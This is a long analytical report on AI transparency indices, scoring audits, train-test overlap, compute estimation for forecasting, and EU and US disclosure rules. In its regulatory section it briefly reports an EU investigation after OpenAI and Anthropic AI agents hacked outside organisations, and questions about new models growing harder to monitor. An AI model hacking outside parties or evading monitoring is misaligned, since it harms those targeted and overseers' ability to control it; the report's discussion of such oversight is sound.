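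Other companies also gave up points openly. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. They could have tried vague answers instead, but perhaps they expected the scorers to reject those or thought a few extra points were not worth the legal review.

Boilerplate may still have raised the 2024 scores, even though scores fell in 2025. Stricter requirements remove points that vague answers used to earn, so scores could fall even if companies kept writing the same way. The most direct test would be to score the 2024 answers against the 2025 requirements. A large loss of points would mean that the old scores had depended on weak rules, while a small loss would mean that the companies whose scores fell had disclosed less. The test would work only for subjects that both editions covered, because 55 of the 2025 indicators were new.

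IBM looks like the best candidate for a Goodhart effect in 2025, since it gained 31 points with answers modelled on the index team's samples. Wan and colleagues also found that answers across the index had become longer and addressed the scoring requirements more directly. Companies writing for points could explain both changes, but so could the team's request for self-contained answers and the format it supplied.

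Most of IBM's answers are hard to dismiss as boilerplate. For the indicator on risk evaluation, IBM published scores for seven kinds of harm, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. It was also the only company to disclose its licensed data sources. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. If the 832,102 processor-hours it reported were for that run, the cost was about $2.40 an hour, a believable rental price for this kind of chip. However, the risk scores were for Granite 3.0, an earlier version than the one in the index, so specific answers can still mislead a reader who doesn't check what they cover.

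Writer also disclosed its costs, which no other company did. It spent $7 million to $8 million, including about $6 million on compute. IBM and Writer thus gained points partly by answering questions that their competitors found too sensitive or too difficult.

They may have done this more for customers than for the index. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM's advertising for its Granite models emphasises trust and the risk of pirated training data. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) had made a related objection to the first edition, arguing that the index really measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. The critique also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open models.

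The 2024 results partly support this criticism. Developers scored 89 per cent on documentation for businesses that build on their models but only 7 per cent on access to training data. The index team noted that developers benefit from helping customers use their models. High scores on such indicators can therefore reflect good product documentation that would have existed without the index. This documentation may be useful to customers but contain little information for researchers about how the company trained the model.

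### The same requirements applied to 41 releases

The index changed its questions in 2025, but Islam and Zaman asked the same 24 of the new questions about every model in their audit. They considered only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The audit had 41 entries from 17 model families. For 27 entries, the developers had released little beyond the weights. For the other 14, they had also released substantial training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them.

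The mean score was 8.9 out of 24, but the entries fell into two separate groups. The 27 entries with limited materials averaged 5.2, and none scored above 10. The other 14 averaged 16.1, and none scored below 14. Part of this gap was inevitable, because entries earned points on some indicators for the same code and data that determined their group.

Ten families had more than one entry, giving 24 comparisons between consecutive entries. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

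| Family | Scores in order | Indicators gained | Indicators lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| K2 (LLM360) | 17, 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Marin | 16, 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | 15, 17, 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 5, 9, 7, 3 | 7 | 9 |
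| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **All** | | **28** | **38** |

The change in a score is the number of indicators gained minus the number lost:

later score − earlier score = gains − losses

Across all the comparisons, this gives 28 − 38 = −10.

OLMo 3 scored 17, the same as OLMo 2, because it gained three indicators, including crawling, and lost three, including training compute. Both releases satisfied another fourteen indicators and failed to satisfy four: the mix of languages, outside access to the data, training time and train-test overlap.

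Some of the disclosures that changed were very rare. OLMo 3 was the only one of the 41 entries to satisfy the crawling indicator, and OLMo 2 was one of only two to satisfy the compute indicator. The two indicators counted equally toward the total score.

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, three of Meta's four gains were for disclosing what it did to the data, why and how. The fourth was for disclosing the number and type of processors. Its two losses concerned the use of data from Meta's own products and the mix of languages. A Facebook user who wanted to know whether Meta had trained on their posts would therefore have found a better answer for Llama 2, despite its lower score.

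Meta lost the language point because its Llama 3.1 report did not give the breakdown by language that the indicator required. The report did describe software that could identify 176 languages, and it gave a total share for multilingual data, 8 per cent. It also gave a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is very useful for comparing models, but Islam and Zaman gave no credit for it because Meta had not explained how it measured or estimated the figure.

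Vague wording did not earn Meta a point either. The first Llama report had listed seven data sources with their shares, including 67 per cent from Common Crawl and 4.5 per cent from Wikipedia. The Llama 2 report described only a new mix of publicly available sources, and Islam and Zaman gave it no credit for disclosing how Meta had acquired the data. In this case, at least, the 2025 requirement distinguished a substantive answer from boilerplate.

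OLMo 3 was the only one of the seven ties in which any indicator changed, and only two of the six rises, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, included losses. The total therefore stayed level or rose despite losses in three of these 13 comparisons. Those three contained six of the 38 losses, and the other 32 occurred in comparisons where the total fell. In this sample, readers could usually tell from the total whether some disclosure had disappeared, but never which one.

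Totals can be more misleading in comparisons between companies, because similar scores can make companies look transparent about the same things. Google and Amazon scored 41 and 39 in the 2025 index but differed on 18 indicators, of which Google satisfied ten and Amazon satisfied the other eight.

A ranking by total score does not reveal a gap that most of the companies share. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine AI providers on what they disclose about changes to their models after release. Totals ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, but the most consistent result was that many of the providers lacked the same specific commitments.

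The 38 losses and 28 gains are not all separate facts, because one statement can earn several points. Phi-3 gained five indicators, including four on user data and licensed data that Phi-4 lost. The scoring rules gave credit to developers that explicitly said they had not used a type of data, so Phi-3 may have earned all four points with a sentence or two, and Phi-4 may have lost them by leaving that out. The three data-processing indicators also often changed together. Counting changes can therefore exaggerate how much new information a release contains, as it did with data labour in the 2024 index.

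Islam and Zaman's audit included no closed models, so its results do not cover the main products of OpenAI or Anthropic. They also generally required a technical report, which favours developers that document their work well. Some entries combined several versions of a model and earned a point if any version met the requirement.

The coding leaves some room for error. GPT-5.6 extracted the evidence and proposed scores. One author then checked every decision against the sources, and the other reviewed the same records. Nobody independently scored the models a second time, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Five of the 11 falls were by a single point, so one wrong decision could have turned any of them into a tie.

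Timing also affects what counts as a loss. Islam and Zaman assessed the documents available in 2026, which gave developers longer to add information about older models. They carried information forward to a newer model only if its developer had made clear that it still applied. Some losses may therefore mean that a developer failed to repeat or link to information that had not changed. To prevent this, each release should list which earlier descriptions still apply and which do not.

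The audit provides no evidence that developers wrote boilerplate to gain points. Most of these models came out before the 2025 requirements existed, and Meta released both Llama 1 and Llama 2 before the first edition of the index. The audit is more useful as a rough guide to how much disclosure varies when developers are not writing to meet those requirements. From one entry to the next, scores changed by an average of 1.7 points out of 24 in either direction, or about seven points on a 100-point scale. The 2025 falls for Amazon, Anthropic and Google were all smaller.

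## Whether scores predict what researchers and forecasters can learn

A transparency score has predictive validity if it predicts a separately measured outcome. For outsiders, the natural outcome is how well they can answer questions about a model's training from what the developer has published. A researcher might ask whether a test's questions were in the training data, and a forecaster might ask how much compute the developer used. If outsiders can answer such questions better when the score is higher, they can use the score as a shortcut. Otherwise they have to look at the individual disclosures.

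### How to test the link

A test could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose a question that matters to outsiders, such as the amount of training compute.
2. They obtain the correct answer for each model, either from public data or from the developer in confidence.
3. Readers who don't know the answer study the developer's public documents for a fixed time and then give an estimate.
4. Researchers measure the error. For compute, a suitable measure is |log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value)|, which equals 1 when the estimate is ten times too high or too low.
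5. They average the errors for each developer and correlate the averages with the index scores. The correlation should be strongly negative if developers with high scores leave readers with small errors.

A second group of readers should answer the questions without the documents, because people may already know a lot about a famous company from the news. The researchers should also remove from the score any indicator that covers the same information as the readers' questions. Otherwise a single point for disclosing compute could make the score correlate with readers' knowledge of compute, even if the other 99 points predicted nothing.

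The small number of companies is a harder problem. With 13 companies, an observed correlation of −0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.82 to 0.07. With 41 model releases, the range would narrow to between −0.70 and −0.23, but releases from the same developer resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

Nobody appears to have tested whether scores on an AI transparency index predict what researchers and forecasters can learn. Islam and Zaman, who scored 41 releases with questions from one such index, state that the scores do not directly measure reproducibility or the usefulness of documentation. Some studies of other documents come closer to such a test. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021) compared objective measures of a text's transparency with experts' ratings of how well it explained a system's task,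 workings and data. In a pilot study, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) asked 23 practitioners and researchers to choose between versions of model documentation. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) relates the reusability of models to how closely their model cards follow a draft documentation standard. But experts can rate an explanation highly, or prefer one layout to another, and still misunderstand the model.

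The published 2025 scores allow a cruder check of whether a company's other points predict how much it discloses about its data and compute. The table uses the category scores from Wan and colleagues.

| Company | Total | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | All other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 9 | 81 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 9 | 61 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 0 | 2 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
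| Google | 41 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Amazon | 39 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 4 | 27 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The rank correlation between the rest of the score (last column) and the combined points for data properties and compute (the two columns before it) is about 0.44. It falls to 0.09 without IBM and Writer, so among the other 11 companies, the rest of the score barely predicts how much a company disclosed about these two subjects. Anthropic has 14 more points than DeepSeek in total but none for data properties or compute, where DeepSeek has five. This check only compares parts of the score with each other, so it cannot show whether readers learned anything from the disclosures.

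### What the training data contains

Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for data properties. The other five all disclosed the size of their data, but researchers can learn little about its contents from its size.

Researchers have learned much more by examining datasets directly. Islam and Zaman cite a study of C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages, that found unexpected sources and benchmark questions in the data. It also found that the filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Another study found mislabelled languages in multilingual web collections, so even a detailed breakdown by language can be wrong. Developers may not know about such problems in their own data, and even a candid summary would then omit them.

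A release can score low even when a lot of information about it is available. The 14 most open releases in the 41-release audit all met the requirement for replicable data, but none earned the point for reporting the mix of languages. A researcher who obtained the data could work out the mix with language-identification software, though this takes time and skill. The result of a test of whether scores predict what readers can learn would therefore depend on whether those readers could analyse the data or only read the documents.

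### Whether test questions leaked into training

Simple arithmetic shows how far train-test overlap can inflate a test result. Suppose a share o of the questions leaked, and the model answers a share s of the leaked questions and a share u of the new ones correctly. Its published result is then

result = o × s + (1 − o) × u

Readers usually want to know how well a model does on new questions. Suppose a model scores 67 per cent on a test with 20 per cent overlap, meaning that 20 per cent of the questions had leaked. If it does at least as well on leaked questions as on new ones, its score on the new ones must be between about 59 per cent (if it got every leaked question right) and 67 per cent. With 60 per cent overlap, its score on new questions could be as low as 17.5 per cent. Readers can therefore use the overlap figure to work out how misleading the overall score could be. If the developer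 also published separate results for leaked and new questions, readers would know the score on new questions directly.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined the main models of 30 developers that had published results on public tests. Three of the researchers, Klyman, Bommasani and Liang, also work on the transparency index. A model earned a point if its training data was public, or if the developer reported overlap specifically enough to be meaningful and clearly described its method. The team contacted every developer that initially scored zero, and three supplied new information.

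Nine models received the point. Four had open training data, which anyone could search for test questions. For the other five, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer had each published an analysis of the overlap between test questions and training data, and Apple had described how it removed test questions before training. Of the 21 models without the point, 20 had no published analysis. For the other, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google had discussed overlap but did not give enough detail about its method.

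Zhang and colleagues chose not to judge the quality of each method, so a point did not guarantee a reliable answer. GPT-4 earned a point for OpenAI's published analysis. OpenAI had also reported strong results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Someone later tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and found that it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones they tried. The newer problems might have been harder, but memorisation is a more natural explanation for such a sharp drop.

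Developers usually look for overlap by searching the training data for strings of words or characters that also appear in the test. This misses translated or paraphrased questions. It can also flag harmless matches, such as the letters of the alphabet or a stock phrase from law school admission tests. Developers also use different string lengths and matching rules, so two companies' overlap figures may not be comparable.

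A model's score depends as much on the scoring rule as on what its developer discloses. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for open data or a suitable analysis, so OLMo, Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 all earned the point. None of the four met the 2025 index's overlap requirement when Islam and Zaman applied it, because they did not accept overlap figures for only some of the tests a developer reported. A researcher could learn the same things about these models under either rule. A validity test using the stricter rule would record a zero for all four, even though anyone can search the data for two of them.

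Reporting has not visibly improved since. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published capability test results, but none adequately disclosed overlap. Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer had earned the point for earlier models in the 2024 study. Because the requirement and the models both changed, this does not prove they now disclose less. Zhang and colleagues had also proposed a standard procedure with shared tests and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it, which the researchers blame on a lack of incentives.

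Without any disclosure, outsiders can learn a little about whether a model was trained on a test's questions. They can give the model the name of the test and the beginning of a question, then see whether it completes the question word for word. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to words, they can check whether it gives high probabilities even to the unusual words in a question, or a higher probability to the questions in their original order than in other orders. These methods generally work only under certain conditions, such as when the questions appeared often enough in training, and a developer could train its model not to reveal the questions. Researchers can largely avoid testing models on questions they were trained on by writing new ones or keeping a test private, though the public has to trust whoever runs a private test.

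### Whether outsiders can reproduce the model

To reproduce a model, researchers need its training data or exact instructions for assembling that data, the training code, and enough computing power to run it. IBM was the only company in the 2025 index to release code that lets others train its model, and it earned all 34 points for upstream disclosures. Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third overall, but neither earned the point for releasing this code, and AI21 Labs did not disclose how much data it used.

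IBM had the highest total score and came closest to making reproduction possible. The other 12 companies scored from 14 to 72, but none released the necessary code, so their totals do not help rank them on reproducibility. A correlation between total score and reproducibility would depend entirely on IBM.

IBM's points also don't show that anyone has successfully repeated its work. Islam and Zaman's classification of 14 releases as open-source or reproducible doesn't show this for those releases either, because they did not try to rebuild them. The only conclusive test would be to train the model again, and IBM put the cost of its final pre-training run alone at $2 million. Training a smaller version with the same code and data would be cheaper, but it might miss problems that appear only at full scale.

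### The gap in forecasters' records

Forecasters often try to predict what AI systems will be able to do as developers use more compute. To do this, they need to know how much compute went into each past system and how capable it was.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces a widely used measure of capability called the 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives a system tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the length at which the system would succeed half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon would be expected to complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the system itself can run.

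Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability from compute but found too little data covering both. The paper audits 62 systems using evidence available by 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 were open-weight and 27 were closed, meaning their developers had not released the weights.

| | Compute estimate | No compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon | 7 closed | 19 closed |
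| No METR horizon | 1 closed, 35 open-weight | None |

Nineteen closed systems in the sample had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. Only seven systems had both measurements, and they came from a limited period, so a trend line through them could reflect better algorithms, better data or changes in testing as much as additional compute.

The missing figures belong to closed systems, particularly recent ones, which are often the systems forecasters care about most. The gaps are therefore not random, and Costa warns that forecasters who treat them as random build companies' disclosure habits into their statistical assumptions.

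Developers are responsible for only part of this gap. The number of systems with both measurements would have risen from seven to 26 if developers had published compute figures for all 19 closed systems, or to 42 if METR had instead measured the 35 open-weight systems. Evaluators can download open-weight models and test them without the developer's help, although large models need expensive hardware.

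The audit covers a selected sample, so its percentages do not describe all AI systems. Costa chose systems mainly because they had records relevant to the planned analysis or were historically or currently important, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. This selection may explain why no system in the sample lacks both measurements. The audit also covers only public evidence, although developers know their own compute. Costa did not compare the findings with index scores, so the audit shows what information forecasters lack but not whether a transparency score would have predicted those gaps.

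More disclosure would not solve every problem the audit found. METR has revised its task set, and Costa compared seven systems with results from both versions. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (plausible range 2.0 to 2.6). Forecasters who combine old and new results without adjustment could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. METR also supplied 52 of the audit's 71 main measurements, so an error in its methods could affect most of the evidence.

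### Estimating compute when the developer earns no point

All 35 open-weight systems in one audit had compute estimates, but only two of the 41 releases in the other met the index's compute requirement. Although the samples differ, the contrast shows how much more readers can learn about a release than a missing point suggests.

Forecasters can often use the rule from the IBM and Writer examples, commonly written as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer says that its model has 70 billion parameters and that it trained on 15 trillion tokens, but does not mention compute:

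C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer would get no points for the compute indicator, but a reader could still calculate a good estimate of compute. If the developer had said only "more than 10 trillion tokens", the reader could conclude that compute was at least 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule is easy to misapply. N must still count only the active parameters, and D must count repeated data each time the developer trained on it. The result also usually leaves out later training stages.

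In the 2025 index, some companies released enough information for this calculation even though they scored lower than companies that did not. Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta points for disclosing the size of their data, and anyone can count the parameters in the weights these companies released. Forecasters can estimate compute for all three, although none earned the compute point. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had higher totals but earned no points for data size or for basic facts such as the number of parameters. AI21 Labs scored higher still and released its weights, but forecasters cannot complete the calculation without the amount of data.

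Forecasters can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page describes multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. OpenAI reported that it had trained ImageGPT, an early image model, for about 2,500 days of processor time on Nvidia V100 chips. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, the total was 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50 per cent, the top of the typical range for large training runs, it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The unknown efficiency changes the estimate by a factor of less than two, which is small when the systems that forecasters compare can differ by factors of thousands.

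### How estimators handle closed models

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to scores, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the closed model's score, combines the estimates from many tests, and considers what is known about the developer's computing resources.

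Forecasters want to learn how capability depends on compute, but this method already assumes a relationship between the two. If they included its estimates in their data, they would partly rediscover that assumption. Epoch AI says such estimates should not be used to study this relationship and labels them so that researchers can exclude them.

Its database has three confidence levels, each with a range intended to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time:

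| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reports the figure, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Some important details are ambiguous, such as the numerical precision of the calculations |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Estimators rely on plausible ranges for unreported hardware or training time |

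GPT-4 is labelled speculative because its compute estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. The label reflects the least certain of the compute, parameter and dataset figures, so the compute estimate for some models may be more reliable than the label suggests.

The widest range is too wide for many purposes. For example, a speculative estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a range of about 1 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and so imposes extra duties on its developer. A forecaster with this estimate could not confidently say whether the model exceeded that threshold.

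The value of an official compute figure therefore depends on what else the developer has published. If every value within a range is treated as equally likely on a log scale, the answer "5 × 10²⁵ FLOP" would provide about 3.5 bits, by the measure of information introduced earlier, to a reader with a confident estimate and about 5.1 bits to a reader with only a speculative one. The index awards one point in both cases.

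### Forecasting without compute figures

Some forecasters leave out the systems they know least about. Denain (2025) plotted test results against compute in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* but had to exclude many of the best-performing models, including OpenAI's o1. Readers of such a chart can see the general trend but not whether the leading closed models follow it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well AI agents would perform at programming, cybersecurity and AI research. They used release dates instead of compute because developers no longer published compute for most leading models. To see how much the substitution mattered, they took 38 models for which they knew both, fitted their forecasts to the older ones, and predicted the test results of the newer ones. In some forecasts, they predicted the results directly from date or compute. In others,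 they first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on users' preferences between chatbot answers or a single number summarising several tests.

| Intermediate measure | Typical error using compute | Typical error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| User-preference rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Summary of several tests | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An error of 0.10 means a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. Compute was slightly more accurate in the direct forecasts, but release date was more accurate in the other two and produced the most accurate forecast overall. Pimpale and colleagues caution that only a few frontier models contributed to these errors, so the differences are noisy.

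For this kind of forecast, a missing compute figure may not matter much. A release date works as a predictor because compute and algorithms have both improved over time, but it cannot separate their effects. A forecaster studying what would happen if investment slowed, or if a country lost access to advanced chips, would still need compute data.

No substitute is available when the question is about compute itself. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will have released above particular compute levels by the end of 2028. Its 90 per cent range is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning based these forecasts on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database and on projections of the total compute available. They left out 2024 models because the database probably did not yet include all of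 them.

The database also covers only notable models, such as those that were highly cited, expensive or widely used. Kumar and Manning therefore expect their median forecasts to be too low, especially for models far smaller than the largest. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own projections and adds that developers are less likely to document these smaller models publicly.

Disclosures from the two companies that earned the compute point in 2025 add little to such a count. IBM's reported figure is about one-eighteenth of 10²⁵ FLOP and Writer's is about one-eighth, so forecasters could have placed both models under the threshold with a rough estimate. Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most compute came from the developers that disclosed the least about it.

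## What regulators can learn from public and confidential disclosure

IBM earned a point for disclosing training compute in the 2025 index, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not. This difference may not matter to the European Commission's AI Office, because it can require all four companies to supply the figure in confidence. A public score measures what anyone can look up, while a regulator's knowledge also depends on what the law lets it demand, what it has asked for, and whether it can check the answers.

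Transparency scores could be misleading about how much regulators know about a company. The EU places its heaviest duties on developers of the most powerful models, so the AI Office may learn the most about companies that publish little.

### The confidential form

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduces the code's chapter on transparency, which includes a standard form. Providers that do not sign the code must meet the same legal duties another way.

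The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each field for one or more of three audiences: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI, and "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products. The form has no column for the public, so the table adds what the separate training summary provides.

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public summary |
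|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges | – |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – | One of three bands |
| Types of data source | Ticked categories | Ticked categories | Ticked categories | Categories, with some names and links |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | About 300 words | About 300 words | – | Partial description |
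| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – | – |
| Training time | Days and processor-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | – | – |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | – | – |

The AI Office can therefore get a more precise compute figure than the index requires, while a business building on the model does not get one. In the energy field, a developer can enter "N/A" if its compute or hardware supplier has not provided critical information, but it must state what kind of information is missing.

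The form has no fields for several items in the index, including carbon emissions, water use, the cost of training and train-test overlap. It also doesn't require a list of crawled domains, so the AI Office would learn more about those from a complete public summary. But developers must use the form to explain how they obtained the rights to data from third parties if the public summary doesn't include this, which might clear up OpenAI's answer of "Other" for GPT-6 Astra.

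The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* supports the chapter but says important information is still missing. It argues that many of the facts people need to evaluate AI systems concern data practices.

Boilerplate could appear in this form too, because developers describe their data processing, their efforts to detect bias and the reasons for their design choices in their own words. A company could fill the recommended 200 or 300 words with sentences that fit any competitor. But the AI Office can ask a follow-up question and penalise a company that does not answer, while an index's scorers can only withhold the point.

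A completed form may also stay in the developer's files, so a regulator entitled to the information may not have it yet. Developers should give downstream companies their information without being asked, but the AI Office receives its part only on request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities have to request information through the AI Office.

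### What the AI Office has asked for

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only approach developers informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers, designed to escalate, that the Office gained on that date. The first is to demand documents and information. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not responding. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the Commission can get access to a model to evaluate it, and can order the developer to reduce risks. In extreme cases, it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September.

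The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Separate requests covered copyright. Some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so not receiving one does not mean a company has been overlooked.

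In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts the Euronews report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. If this is right, voluntary disclosure can fall short for a regulator just as it can for the public. Unlike the public, the regulator can follow up with formal requests, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing.

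According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These accounts do not mention questions about training compute or energy, though the AI Office may have asked them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, thinks the requests show that the Office expects companies to have checked whether their models are covered and prepared their documentation. The enforcement steps reported up to late November were requests for information, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that these are not public findings about a company.

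### Safety duties in three American states

The newest American state laws for the largest developers deal mainly with safety procedures and leave out most of what the European form covers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

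New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue level to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

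SB 53 determines which companies it covers partly by training compute, but it doesn't require those companies to publish the figure. They also don't have to describe their training data, which California deals with separately in AB 2013. A developer could probably comply fully with SB 53 without earning any of the index's 34 points for how it built its model. Conversely, IBM's detailed answers about data and energy would not show how quickly it could respond to a dangerous incident.

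In the Illinois audits, an auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its published procedures. Neither a public framework nor an incident report gives regulators that check. How much the audits reveal about training will depend on what the auditors examine, and even a thorough safety audit might not establish where the training data came from.

### A model near the legal threshold

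The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold shows what a regulator gains from confidential figures. The following model is invented.

Its developer has published the required training summary and ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text. It has disclosed nothing about parameters, hardware or compute. From the model's speed and price, outside analysts guess that it has between 50 and 500 billion parameters, all of them active. The usual rule, six operations per parameter per token, gives a minimum of

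6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training compute has no maximum estimate because the top band for tokens has no upper limit. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public documents whether the model's training compute is well below the EU threshold or more than ten times above it.

The AI Office then requests the relevant fields of the form. The developer reports 1.1 × 10¹¹ parameters, 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, 3 × 10⁵ days of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips and 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On its face, the last figure puts the model 4 per cent below the threshold. The other answers provide two checks:

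- **Parameters and tokens.** Multiplying them by six gives 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the developer rounded both numbers, the true product could be anywhere from about 9.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵.
- **Hardware.** An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision commonly used in training. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that, the total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding in the processor time alone gives a range of 8.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

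Both checks support the reported figure, and either would have exposed a tenfold understatement. But neither is precise enough to show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

The answer may depend on what the developer counted. The Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which under its preamble includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. If the 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only pre-training, later stages would need to add just over 4 per cent to take the model past the threshold. The developer must describe its measurement method in the form, and here that description could matter more than any of the numbers. If the developer wrote only that it had used "standard industry methods", the AI Office would have to ask for a breakdown by stage.

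The other audiences could not tell whether the true value was above the threshold. A national authority would receive only an order of magnitude, which could be 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ depending on how the developer rounded. The public would see 1 × 10²⁵ if the developer met the index's requirement of one significant figure, and that figure covers values on both sides of the threshold.

Many cases are easier. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. IBM's published figure falls clearly between the two thresholds, so a regulator could classify the model from public documents alone. For the invented model, California would need the confidential figure to confirm that the model doesn't exceed the state's threshold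 of 10²⁶ FLOP, but an approximate figure would be enough.

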